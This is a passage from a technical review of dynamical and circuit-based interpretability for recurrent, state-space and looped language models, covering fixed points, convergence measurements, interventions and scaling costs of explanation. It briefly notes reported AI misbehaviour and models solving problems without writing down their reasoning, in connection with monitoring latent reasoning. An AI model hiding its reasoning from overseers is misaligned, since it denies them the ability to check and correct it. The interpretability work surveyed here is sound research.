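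The step at which q crossed one half also predicted when accuracy would fail. Across 107 runs on permutations, the logarithm of that step had a correlation of 0.87 with the logarithm of the longest length the network passed. The crossing usually came before accuracy failed, and q was typically already about 0.97 at the longest length passed. Thresholds of 1, 2 and 4 predicted failure as well as one half did.

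This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities come from how well the readout can separate the states on long sequences. Anyone who can run the network on sequences that long and knows the true arrangements could measure its accuracy directly. A stronger test would estimate the drift from sequences of 60 tokens and use it to predict the failure at 500. Chung and colleagues say they can't recover the drift in their formula from a trained network, so they tested only its observable consequences.

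### What carries over to large models

The theorem applies to layers of any size, from two state variables to millions, and using it doesn't require finding fixed points or computing eigenvalues. It covers a whole class of architectures, whereas most dynamical analyses of trained networks have to be repeated for each network.

But the theorem does not say how long a model will track correctly, and size can affect that. Chung and colleagues derive a limit on the separation between n states whose readouts occupy r dimensions and lie within a distance B of their average:

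M ≤ 2B / (n^(1/r) − 1)

For the 120 permutations of five objects, the separation between states can be at most 0.20B in two dimensions and 1.25B in five. A larger model can place its states further apart, and better training may reduce the error at each step. If the errors take 100,000 tokens to add up, they don't matter in practice for a model that reads 10,000-token documents.

The experiments give little indication of how long a large model would track state accurately. The networks tested had recurrent states of 32 to 128 dimensions, and each learned a single artificial task from scratch. Chung and colleagues leave more language-like tasks, such as following the execution of a program, to later work. It is also unclear how much exact tracking ordinary text requires. Merrill and colleagues note that the difficulty depends on the format. When each move lists only the starting and ending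 squares, following a chess game is as hard as composing permutations of five objects. The usual notation names the piece, which may make the game easier to follow.

Grazzi and colleagues trained larger models on text, with up to 1.3 billion parameters for DeltaNet and 370 million for Mamba. Allowing negative eigenvalues left general language performance about the same and improved DeltaNet's predictions of code and mathematics. They didn't test whether these models could correct a disturbed state, and a search found no such test on any pretrained Mamba or DeltaNet model. One could test this by giving a model a long list of swaps, disturbing its recurrent state partway through, and measuring whether the error shrinks relative to the distance between the states for different arrangements.

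### Nonlinear and hybrid alternatives

One way to give a linear model richer transitions is to apply the same layer repeatedly to each token until its output stops changing. Movahedi and colleagues do this in their Fixed-Point RNNs. If Λ is diagonal and Q is a matrix that mixes the units, the result h_t satisfies

h_t = Λh_{t-1} + QBx_t + (I − Q)h_t

Moving the last term to the left and multiplying by Q⁻¹ gives

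h_t = Q⁻¹Λh_{t-1} + Bx_t

The repeated diagonal layer is therefore equivalent to a single step with the full matrix Q⁻¹Λ. This step can represent more transitions, but it is still affine, so the theorem rules out correction.

Movahedi and colleagues then let the matrices depend on the previous output as well, mainly because this raised accuracy on a copying task from 11 to 94 percent. The change also makes the update nonlinear, so error correction becomes possible. Their tests on permutations of five objects trained this nonlinear version on sequences of 16 tokens. Because the tests used the nonlinear version, the results don't separate the benefit of full matrices from that of nonlinearity. The tests also didn't measure error correction.

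In *Implicit Language Models are RNNs*, Schöne, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) used a nonlinear version of the same idea from the start. In their implicit state-space models, the decay factors depend on the output of the previous repetition, which depends on the recurrent state. At convergence, each state is a nonlinear function of the one before. They trained a 16-layer Mamba-2 and an implicit Mamba-2 on sequences of 32 permutations of five objects. The ordinary model failed on longer sequences, while the implicit one could handle sequences of up to 128 by using more repetitions.

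Schöne and colleagues also trained implicit language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on 207 billion tokens. The largest implicit Mamba-2 had a perplexity of 7.70, compared with 8.28 for an ordinary Mamba-2 trained on the same data, though it needed many more passes through its layers. They tested these large models on general text and common-sense questions, but not on permutations. The models' fixed points are also a different kind from those in the flip-flop network. The state converges while the model processes one token, which doesn't imply that it will return to the right value over many tokens.

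Chung and colleagues suggest combining affine layers with attention or with nonlinear recurrent layers, but they didn't test any hybrids. The theorem doesn't apply to attention, because attention doesn't carry a recurrent state. In their tests, however, a transformer with attention alone learned parity and addition modulo 6 only up to 60 tokens, and it never learned the permutations.

Their other suggestion is a nonlinear network that can train in parallel, such as ParaRNN. However, the limit on recurrent weights in the 7-billion-parameter ParaRNN language models leaves them only one resting state for each repeated token. A token that means "leave the cups alone" has to preserve all six orders of the cups, but if it repeats for long enough in these models, all six must converge to the same state. Removing the limit could help, since a unit that follows h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1}) has two stable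 states, near 0.96 and −0.96. It is unknown whether a model of that size would train well without the limit.

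## Looped language models: fixed points at the billion-parameter scale

A looped language model recurs over depth, rather than over the text as an LSTM or Mamba does. Its input stays constant by design, because no new word arrives between passes through the looped layers. Researchers had to impose this condition artificially on LSTM language models.

### A state that covers the whole text

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn-0125, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two ordinary layers turn the text into vectors e. A core of four layers then updates a state s, which starts as random numbers:

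s_r = R(e, s_{r−1})

The core receives the vectors e again on every pass (input injection), and two final layers turn the last state into predictions. During training, the number of passes was random, averaging 32, and gradients flowed back through only the last eight. The training loss did not directly reward convergence.

The state has 5,280 entries per token. For 100 tokens that makes 528,000 variables, and a full Jacobian would have about 279 billion entries. But each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the Jacobian is block-triangular. Its eigenvalues are those of its 100 diagonal blocks, one per token. Each block has about 28 million entries, less than twice as many as the Jacobian of Hannagan's image classifier. As with stacked layers, the eigenvalues therefore leave out the influence of one token on another.

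ByteDance's Ouro models, by contrast, loop all their layers four times and use the text only to set the starting state, so the update is s_r = F(s_{r−1}). If every starting state led to the same fixed point, the model would eventually make the same predictions for all texts of the same length. To be useful, this kind of loop must either stop before that happens or have many fixed points, with the text determining which one it reaches.

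### Which models converge

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested four main models on 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. Besides Huginn-0125 and the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, they used Parcae, with 770 million parameters, and a version of Llama with a billion parameters that other researchers had converted into a looped model. They ran each model for 128 passes and measured how far the state after each layer l on pass r was from its value on the last pass:

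‖h_{l,r} − h_{l,128}‖

This distance must reach zero at pass 128, so only an early drop is evidence of convergence. In Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, it fell rapidly and stayed low, but Ouro kept drifting. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Ouro, which was trained with only four passes. However, training with many passes doesn't explain the difference by itself, since Parcae was trained with an average of only eight.

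Step size would have been a less reliable measure of convergence, because Ouro's steps also shrank to a low level although its state did not converge. For example, if the step on pass r has length 1/r and every step points the same way, the 128th step is less than 1 percent as long as the first, yet the state moves 3.35 units between passes 4 and 128 and would never converge.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., October 2026) studied eight models and counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first ones.

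| Model | Text re-enters on every pass | Distance to pass 128 | Tokens that settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | Yes | Converges | 98–100% |
| Parcae | Yes | Converges (770M) | 98–100% (1.3B) |
| Converted Llama | Yes | Converges | Not tested |
| Ouro 1.4B | No | Drifts | 10–19% |
| Ouro 2.6B | No | Not in the main test | 93–96% |

In the larger Ouro, steps shrink enough over six passes for most tokens to count as settled, but that doesn't establish that the model would stay near the same state for another hundred passes. LoopUS, which also receives the text only once, settles too, with the help of a gate that smooths its updates.

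Olszowiec and colleagues also added random noise to the starting state at the last token of the prompt, which tests how widely states converge. With noise four times as large as the state, every model without input injection produced broken or unrelated text. The models with input injection remained about as fluent, and as likely to refuse a request, even with noise fifty times as large as the state. This is expected if a text has one large basin of attraction, though these models start from random states anyway. The wording of their answers still changed, and at the highest noise level their similarity to the undisturbed answers was only 0.39 to 0.77, possibly because small remaining differences changed a token and the texts then diverged.

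### A different resting state after each layer

A loop that has reached a fixed point still changes the state from one layer to the next. Let B₁, …, B_k be the layers, and suppose that one complete pass leaves X unchanged:

B_k(… B₂(B₁(X)) …) = X

Let Y = B₁(X) be the state after the first layer. Applying the other layers to Y gives X, and applying B₁ again gives Y. So Y is a fixed point of the same loop started one layer later. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point. In the converted Llama, whose loop has six layers, each token's state passes through the same six points repeatedly.

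The model returns to the same state after every complete pass, so this cycle is unlike the repeating patterns in LSTM-generated text. The choice of starting layer doesn't affect stability, because the Jacobian of the loop is a product of the layers' Jacobians, and moving a square matrix from one end of the product to the other leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

Attention has to settle along with the state. A layer computes its attention scores from products of state vectors, and the softmax function turns those scores into weights without amplifying small changes. Blayney and colleagues use this to show that the attention weights can change by at most a constant times the change in the state:

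‖S(X_r) − S(X_{r−1})‖ ≤ (Bκ/√d) ‖X_r − X_{r−1}‖

S(X) is the matrix of attention weights, B limits the size of the state, κ is the size of the layer's combined query and key matrices, and d is the width of an attention head. If the state stops moving, the right-hand side becomes zero. The constant in the bound could be large, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee that attention is stable while the state still moves a little. In practice, attention at each layer stayed very similar across the first eight passes, even in Ouro, but Ouro's attention drifted at later passes.

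### Input injection and the spectral radius

Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights to separate the effect of the architecture from that of training. Most of these models converged with input injection, but none converged without it. Ouro's arrangement of normalization steps was unstable even with injection.

Cosine similarity made one of the unstable designs appear to converge. The design's state grew without limit, so each new contribution became small compared with the total and barely changed its direction. Cosine similarity may also have been misleading in Mamba-130M, for a related reason.

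They partly explain the effect of injection with an equation from the work on Parcae:

x_{r+1} = A x_r + B e + N(x_r, e)

N contains all the nonlinear parts of the block. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, which carries the old state forward at full strength. With injection, a learned matrix mixes the old state with e, and its part A can shrink the old state. The spectral radius of A, which is the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, must be below 1 for the linear part to converge. For trained models, they report these values:

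| Model | Spectral radius of A |
|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 0.24 |
| Converted TinyLlama | 0.45 |
| Converted Llama | 0.48 |
| Converted OLMo-2 | 0.52 |

A radius of 0.52, taken alone, would give a time constant of about 1.5 passes. But Blayney and colleagues warn that the equation doesn't hold for Huginn or Ouro, because these models normalize the state that passes between layers, so Huginn's 0.24 can't be interpreted the same way as the other values.

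Even where the equation holds, A is only part of the Jacobian at the fixed point. The rest is the derivative of N, which contains the attention and feedforward layers. In the one-dimensional system x_{r+1} = 0.5x_r + tanh(2x_r), A is 0.5, but the slope at zero is 2.5, so zero is unstable. The radii in the table are consistent with the convergence that Blayney and colleagues observed, but don't prove it.

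A controlled experiment gives better evidence that A matters. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae in which A was a single fixed number from 0.25 to 1. The models used at most 16 passes in training. When the model with A = 1 was run for longer, its state grew, its predictions got worse, and its attention patterns drifted. With A = 0.25, the state, predictions and attention patterns all stayed stable.

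### Orbits and sliders

Some tokens in Huginn do not seem to converge. Geiping and colleagues projected the states of single tokens onto their principal components and found that many went straight to a fixed point. But the token "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette circled, which they call an orbit, and the token "wrong" in another prompt drifted in one direction, which they call a slider. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states. Geiping and colleagues suggested that orbits might help with arithmetic, as periodic patterns do in some ordinary transformers, and that the model could use a slider to count passes, but they did not test either idea.

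Blayney and colleagues looked for these paths in every token of the GSM8K test set. Their algorithm counts a token as converged if the cosine similarity between its state and its final state is at least 0.95 on 90 percent of passes. It then checks the other tokens for regular oscillations or a steady trend. In Huginn, about 0.02 percent of tokens failed to converge. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots, this rose to 0.14 percent, and 2.8 percent of questions contained at least one such token. A prompt of the same length made only of padding tokens gave 0.05 percent, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. In the converted Llama, the share of tokens that failed to converge rounded to zero with every prompt.

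These percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye. A cosine of 0.95 allows an angle of 18 degrees, so a small orbit could count as a fixed point. Rare behavior can also matter, like the sentiment networks' response to "not". But on the question with the largest orbit, the general attention pattern hardly changed.

Some orbits may also just be slow convergence. A pair of complex eigenvalues with magnitude 0.99 makes the state spiral toward the fixed point, and 28 percent of the original deviation would remain after 128 passes. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) leaves open whether orbits take part in the computation or are only a remainder that fades slowly after the rest of the state has settled. Removing the circling component and checking whether the answer changes would help distinguish the two.

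### Using convergence to save computation

If a looped model has reached its fixed point, the path it took there does not affect its output. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used this to make models based on Huginn's design, with up to 1.6 billion parameters, more efficient.

A transformer stores vectors called keys and values for earlier tokens so later tokens can attend to them. A looped model normally stores a separate set for every pass. At a fixed point, these sets become nearly identical, so the model can keep only the last one. With five passes, this cut storage to a third, and models trained with Huang and colleagues' method for choosing the number of passes lost at most 0.4 points of average accuracy. In a model trained with a fixed number of passes and gradients through all of them, keeping only the last set reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 50.6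 to 21.2 percent. Training therefore has to encourage convergence, even in a model with input injection.

Training can also use the fixed point. A gradient through only the last b passes leaves out JᵇD, where J is the Jacobian at the fixed point and D is the effect of the parameters on the fixed point. If J halved every deviation, four passes would capture 94 percent of the effect. For reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues saved the final states from text generation and computed gradients from those, which made each update twice as fast. They also trained a smaller network to predict the fixed points for a prompt, which made processing long prompts up to 1.79 times faster but lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 4.5 points.

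These savings are a practical test of convergence, because discarding the earlier passes would have done more damage if the states were still changing in ways that mattered. Huang and colleagues also found that tokens converge after different numbers of passes, and that a later token can converge before an earlier one. None of these shortcuts requires knowing what a fixed point represents.

### Solving for the fixed point directly

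Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, made the fixed point part of the model's definition. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer first proposes an output y₀. A second, usually smaller, network T then refines the proposal, and a numerical solver looks for a y* that satisfies

y* = T(y*, y₀)

The solver combines several recent estimates of y to choose the next one. It stops when another application of T would change y only slightly, so the number of passes can vary by input. Memory use during training doesn't grow with the number of passes, because the gradient is computed from the solution rather than from the passes leading to it.

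With 770 million parameters, the Attractor Model had a perplexity of 12.09, compared with 12.49 for Parcae and 13.08 for a transformer of the same size. Convergence again depended heavily on input injection. In a 60-million-parameter version, 99.7 percent of tokens converged when y₀ was injected at every step, compared with 12.4 percent when it was used only as the starting point.

The name "attractor" slightly overstates what the method guarantees, because a solver of this kind can find a fixed point that repeated application of T would move away from. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that the exact gradient discourages unstable solutions because it contains the factor (I − J)⁻¹, which can become very large near instability. But they trained their language models with a gradient that takes less compute and omits this factor. The evidence for stability therefore comes mainly from their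 measurements, in which the trained network quickly converged to a single point when applied repeatedly.

After training, the solver was almost unnecessary. The first proposal, y₀, was already so close to the fixed point that the model did nearly as well with no refinement. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization. It reduces the compute needed to run the model, but it also means that explaining the model requires mostly explaining the ordinary transformer that produces y₀. The fixed point is easy to find and contains the prediction, but the dynamics around it contribute little to producing that prediction.

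### How a fixed point can hide the computation

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit on what we can learn from measurements near a fixed point. Once a loop has converged, skipping a pass changes nothing, and the Jacobian is the same on every later pass. Both facts hold whatever the model did on the earlier passes, so we can't use either to identify its method.

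One study trained 64 small looped transformers on two simple tasks with binary digits. All were perfect on sequences of the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sequences ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Skipping a pass never changed a correct answer in any of the 50 models with enough correct answers to test. The similarity of Jacobians between passes had no clear relation to accuracy on longer sequences.

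Zhang and colleagues inferred the algorithm from how long each output took to reach its final value, rather than from the fixed point itself. On tasks that required composing permutations, like the cups in the previous section, the models worked through the sequence from left to right. A model trained with as many passes as tokens solved one more position on each pass, and one trained with half as many passes solved two. The researchers confirmed this order by replacing states partway through and tracking which later outputs changed.

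A large model's top prediction for a token can also reach its final value long before the model's state settles. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in six of their eight models, 76 to 89 percent of generated tokens already had their final top prediction after one pass. In Huginn, only 33 percent did, and reaching 90 percent took eight to eleven passes. The difficulty of the mathematics problems had almost no effect on how many tokens settled or how often the top prediction changed.

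### What the resting state contains

Blayney and colleagues compared the roles of layers in looped models and ordinary transformers by measuring how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. The pattern within one pass correlated with that of an ordinary transformer at 0.89 for the converted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro, and −0.24 for Huginn. Parcae's result is stronger evidence than the converted Llama's, because the converted Llama started with an ordinary Llama's weights. They also trained linear classifiers to pick the right answer to science questions from the models' states. In Huginn, accuracy rose sharply over the first ten or so passes and then leveled off, so its loop makes the answer easier to read as the state approaches the fixed point.

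*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that similar classifiers can predict whether Ouro's answer will be correct before the model gives it. Classifiers trained on the second or third pass also worked on the fourth. But a classifier can find information that the model never uses. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes that reading states through the model's own output layer has the same limitation, and combines such readings with interventions.

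Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, went furthest in identifying specific content. Their tool averages the Jacobian from one layer to a later one over 1,000 texts. Multiplying a state by this average and applying the model's output layer gives a list of words the state tends to promote. The method linearizes around typical states from many texts instead of around a fixed point.

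For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable in Huginn's states from the second or third of 16 passes until the end. The method also helped explain a mistake. Asked what currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Huginn answered the euro, and words for Italy hardly appeared in its states. Ouro correctly answered the lira, and in its states "Italy" became more prominent from pass to pass while "euro" faded.

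Wang and Reid then tested whether Huginn's state stores such content. Partway through a run, they replaced the injected prompt with one that differed by one word. The model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when they switched prompts at pass 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one ranked near the top within about four.

A system with one attractor per text should behave this way, because changing the text moves the attractor and the state follows. Huginn differs from the flip-flop network, whose fixed points stored bits while there was no input. Huginn receives the text again on every pass, so its fixed point doesn't have to store anything. When Wang and Reid removed the injected text at pass 8, the answer became unreadable almost immediately. This result agrees with the swap, though it is less clear evidence because the model had never been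 given an empty input of this kind.

Changing the state directly had more limited effects. When Wang and Reid replaced one concept in Huginn's state with another, the new one appeared among the model's top five words in 98 percent of cases. When the answer required a further step of reasoning from the replaced concept, it changed as expected in only 13 percent of cases, though Huginn answered only 44 percent of these questions correctly before the change. In Ouro, the replacement worked in 21 percent of cases when they made it on the second pass alone, because later passes partly restored the original answer, and in 38 percent when they repeated it on all the remaining passes.

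The method can identify only concepts that are single tokens, and it can't detect information that doesn't influence the model's next output. It therefore gives a partial list of what a state contains and doesn't explain how the model arrived at that state.

Neither Wang and Reid nor Blayney and colleagues did for these models what Maheswaranathan and colleagues did for the sentiment LSTM, where the eigenvectors at the slow points showed which words moved the state and in which direction. For a looped model with input injection, the corresponding calculation starts from s* = R(e, s*). A small change in the text vectors moves the fixed point by

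Δs* ≈ (I − J)⁻¹ J_in Δe

where J and J_in are the derivatives of R with respect to the state and the text vectors. One could compute this for a single token in Huginn and compare the prediction with the shift that follows when one word of the prompt changes. Swapping a word may be too large a change for a linear formula, in which case the size of the error would show how far the linearization can be trusted.

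## Circuit analysis and whether dynamics avoids its scaling problem

Circuit analysis explains a behavior by finding the components of a network that produce it and the connections between them. The components can be attention heads, neurons or features, which are directions in the network's activity that each tend to represent one concept. Researchers then remove or change the components and check whether the behavior changes as predicted, as Lakretz and colleagues did with the LSTM units for grammatical number. The method is hard to scale because a language model has an enormous number of behaviors and each one takes a lot of work to explain.

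### The cost of one explanation

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The standard tools still worked at that size and identified a small set of attention heads and feedforward layers involved in the task. Some heads seemed to identify the right option by its place in the list, such as "second item". This account fit the heads' behavior with ordinary answer labels but only partly explained it when the labels were random. The variety of inputs that a full explanation has to cover was a bigger obstacle than the model's size.

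Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a more automated method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. They trained 30 million features, each active only occasionally, to substitute for the model's feedforward neurons. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing how strongly the active features influence one another and the output. They labeled the features, grouped related ones by hand, and tested the result on the original model.

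In the graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, and the researchers found several such parallel routes for almost every prompt.

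Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, the overall picture usually becomes clear within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. At 90 minutes each, 10,000 prompts would take one person 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work, and yield about 2,500 satisfying explanations.

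Some of the gaps are built into the method. The graph copies its attention patterns from the original model, so it doesn't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. It also contains uninterpretable error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Copying the step sizes from the original run would be a similar shortcut for Mamba, but it would leave unexplained the quantities that determined what the model remembered in Yarden and colleagues' phonebook experiments.

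Software can do part of this work. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes manual analysis as the bottleneck and automatically groups features by how they respond to a set of test prompts. On two circuits for naming capitals, the groups averaged 0.53 on a measure of how much of the prompt's influence on the answer passes through the chosen features, so the explanation missed nearly half of that influence even on a standard example.

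### Whether neurons have several roles

Researchers turned to features because single neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things. If a neuron has five roles, a complete account has to describe all of them, and removing the neuron disturbs all five. Features only partly solve this problem. For example, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about the state's law and government, which had little to do with that prompt but could matter in another.

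Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), disputes that neurons are such arbitrary mixtures. In preliminary audits of the transformer Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles", the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range, have one main job, and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

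*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent, so an explanation can ignore most neurons at any given token. AI research agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text rarely has anything to do with a neuron's topic. In a harder test, activity simulated from a removed neuron's description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from its removal.

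If these results hold up, they ease two parts of the scaling problem, because each neuron would have fewer roles and people would have less work to do. A list of neuron descriptions still doesn't explain how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Both studies come from one company, Goodfire, and concern feedforward neurons, whereas a recurrent model keeps its memory in its state. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures, and suggests that the techniques may no longer carry over directly if fully recurrent models become the norm.

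Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solution it can measure. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic toward research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include recent misbehavior by AI systems and the growing ability of models to solve problems without writing down their reasoning. These changes respond to urgent needs, so they are weak evidence that complete explanations are out of reach.

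### Circuits in Mamba

Circuit methods transferred to Mamba fairly easily. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They found a bottleneck in layer 39. Its short convolution moves information about each name one position forward, and its recurrent state then stores the names in a form that a linear readout can recover. They call this a partial explanation.

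Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for where Mamba recalls facts, such as the city where a landmark stands. They disrupted a run and then restored activity at single locations. The middle layers mattered most at the last word of the subject, while later layers mattered at the end of the prompt, a pattern similar to that in transformers. They could also change a single fact by editing one weight matrix. Each of the two Mamba studies explains one kind of behavior, so they show that the tools work on a recurrent model but not that the number of explanations stays manageable.

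*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish et al., 2026) presents a circuit whose description doesn't get longer as the model grows. The task lists pairs of tokens, such as A 6, B 3, C 7, and then repeats the first token of one pair. If the repeated token is B, the model should output 3.

They first analyzed a one-layer Mamba without gates, nonlinear functions or decay. Its convolution joins each value to the key before it, and the recurrence adds their product to the state. If k_i and v_i are the vectors for the ith key and value, the relevant part of the state is

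H = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ

When the model receives a query q, it computes

Hq = Σ_i v_i (k_i · q)

If the keys are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, the product k_i · q is 1 for the matching key and 0 for the rest, so only the matching key's value remains. Giving every token its own perpendicular direction takes as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. With 1,024 tokens, H would need 1,024² entries, or about a million.

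The model can instead pack the vectors into fewer dimensions, where they are only nearly perpendicular. Each wrong fact then adds a little interference. Suppose there are 16 facts and each of the 15 wrong ones adds 0.05 with a random sign. The total is typically about 0.2, because most of the contributions cancel, although in the worst case it is 0.75. Koren and colleagues prove that the state size needed for reliable recall grows as

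N · D ∝ N_f log V

where N is the number of state variables per channel, D is the model's width, N_f is the number of facts and V is the vocabulary size. Doubling the number of facts doubles the required state, and so does raising the vocabulary from a thousand tokens to a million. They also prove that no model can do better by more than a constant factor.

To look for this circuit in trained models, they multiplied the state by the model's own input and output matrices, which converts it back into a table of keys against values. The raw state showed no clear pattern, but the converted one showed the stored pairs. This supports the view of recall as compression followed by decompression. It also suggests that Wagh and Singh's classifiers on raw Mamba states could have missed information that the model can retrieve. The theory predicted recall accuracy well for the simplified model but needed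 an extra fitted constant for the full Mamba.

A fixed-point analysis would explain very little here. Without decay, the Jacobian of the simplified model's recurrence is the identity matrix whatever facts the state contains, and every state is a fixed point when nothing new is written. To explain the model, a researcher has to know which directions stand for which keys and values, and the Jacobian doesn't contain that information.

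The convolution that joins neighboring tokens appears in the circuits for names and for recall, and in Bondaschi and colleagues' account of how Mamba counts transitions. Circuits can therefore share parts, so later ones could take less work to explain than the first.

### Why dynamics might scale better

The best argument that dynamical analysis scales better than circuit analysis is that the size of its description can depend on the task instead of the network. The classifiers with N classes needed at most N − 1 dimensions, regardless of how many hundreds of units they had. A circuit description that lists individual units would usually get longer as the network got wider.

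A second argument is that different networks can share the same dynamics. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained thousands of networks to store bits, produce sine waves, or add up one of two noisy inputs. The networks differed in architecture and other design choices. Architectures could often be distinguished by comparing the shape of the networks' activity, but the arrangement of fixed points and the transitions between them were mostly the same for networks trained on the same task.

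Universality could greatly reduce the work of explaining a new network. If the same arrangement recurs across networks, a researcher can test for it instead of starting again, which is harder when the explanation refers to unit 776 of one model. But Qian and Pehlevan's alternative flip-flop networks show that the usual solution isn't the only possible one. Universality also saves work from one network to the next, whereas the difficulty with a language model is the number of tasks a single network performs.

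Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) addressed that problem in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They trained single networks on a set of short laboratory tasks, with an input indicating the current task, and found that the networks reused the same pieces of dynamics, or motifs, across tasks. For example, the networks used the same ring of attracting states for tasks that required remembering a direction. A trained network could also learn a new task quickly by recombining its existing motifs.

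With enough reuse, the number of motifs could grow much more slowly than the number of tasks. Suppose each task combines one of 10 ways to take in information, one of 10 ways to store it and one of 10 ways to respond. Then 30 parts make 1,000 possible tasks. Driscoll and colleagues' tasks had a similar structure, with shared periods for a stimulus, a memory and a response, so reuse was a natural solution. Nobody knows whether a language model's behaviors divide into parts as neatly.

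In networks whose units were restricted to positive activity, each motif depended on its own cluster of units, and removing a cluster impaired the tasks that used its motif. This is much like a result from circuit analysis, since the parts identified from the network's dynamics were the same as those identified from the units that produce them.

### A flip-flop with twenty bits

A larger version of the flip-flop task shows what a short description requires. Suppose a network stores n bits, each in a separate memory with two stable points and one unstable point between them. A fixed point of the whole system is any combination of fixed points of the parts, so there are 3ⁿ in total. The number with exactly k unstable directions is

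C(n, k) 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n bits.

For three bits, the formula gives 27 fixed points: 8 stable points, 12 saddles with one unstable direction, 6 saddles with two, and 1 point unstable in all three directions. Sussillo and Barak found 26 in their trained network, but these included 16 saddles with one unstable direction and 2 with four, so the network was not simply three separate memories.

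For 20 bits, the formula gives 10,485,760 saddles with one unstable direction, in addition to the 2²⁰ stable points. There are almost 3.5 billion fixed points in total. Describing the same system as 20 separate memories takes only 60 fixed points, three for each bit.

Low dimension alone doesn't shorten the list, since a million stable points fit easily in 20 dimensions. The description becomes short only after someone divides the system into 20 parts and shows that they work independently. Such a decomposition is also the goal of circuit analysis.

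The parts can be hard to find because each bit may be spread over all the units. The eigenvectors at a stable point don't identify the parts if the network treats the bits alike, because the 20 relevant eigenvalues are then equal and any mixture of the 20 directions is also an eigenvector. The same ambiguity is more extreme in Koren and colleagues' simplified Mamba.

In the flip-flop task, each bit has its own input channel, so a researcher can send a pulse down one channel and see which direction the state moves in. Text has no such channels, and a word like "she" can carry information about grammar, gender and the person under discussion at once. The researcher therefore needs another way to separate and label these effects, such as features. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo likewise needed lists of positive and negative words to interpret the directions in their sentiment networks.

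Whether the bits are independent also has to be tested. Flipping each of the 20 bits from one starting state takes 20 experiments, but these would miss a connection that appears only when three other bits are on. If the bits interact in many such ways, the description grows again, regardless of the method used to produce it.

Circuit analysis has no settled rule for dividing up a network either. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that drawing a circuit's boundaries is the central problem rather than an implementation detail, and draws connections to methods for inferring dynamical systems from data. Most dynamical analyses so far have avoided this problem by using networks trained on one task whose parts were known in advance. For a language model, researchers would have to repeat the analysis for sentiment, grammatical number and every other quantity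 of interest, much as they do in circuit analysis.

### Counting characters with features and geometry

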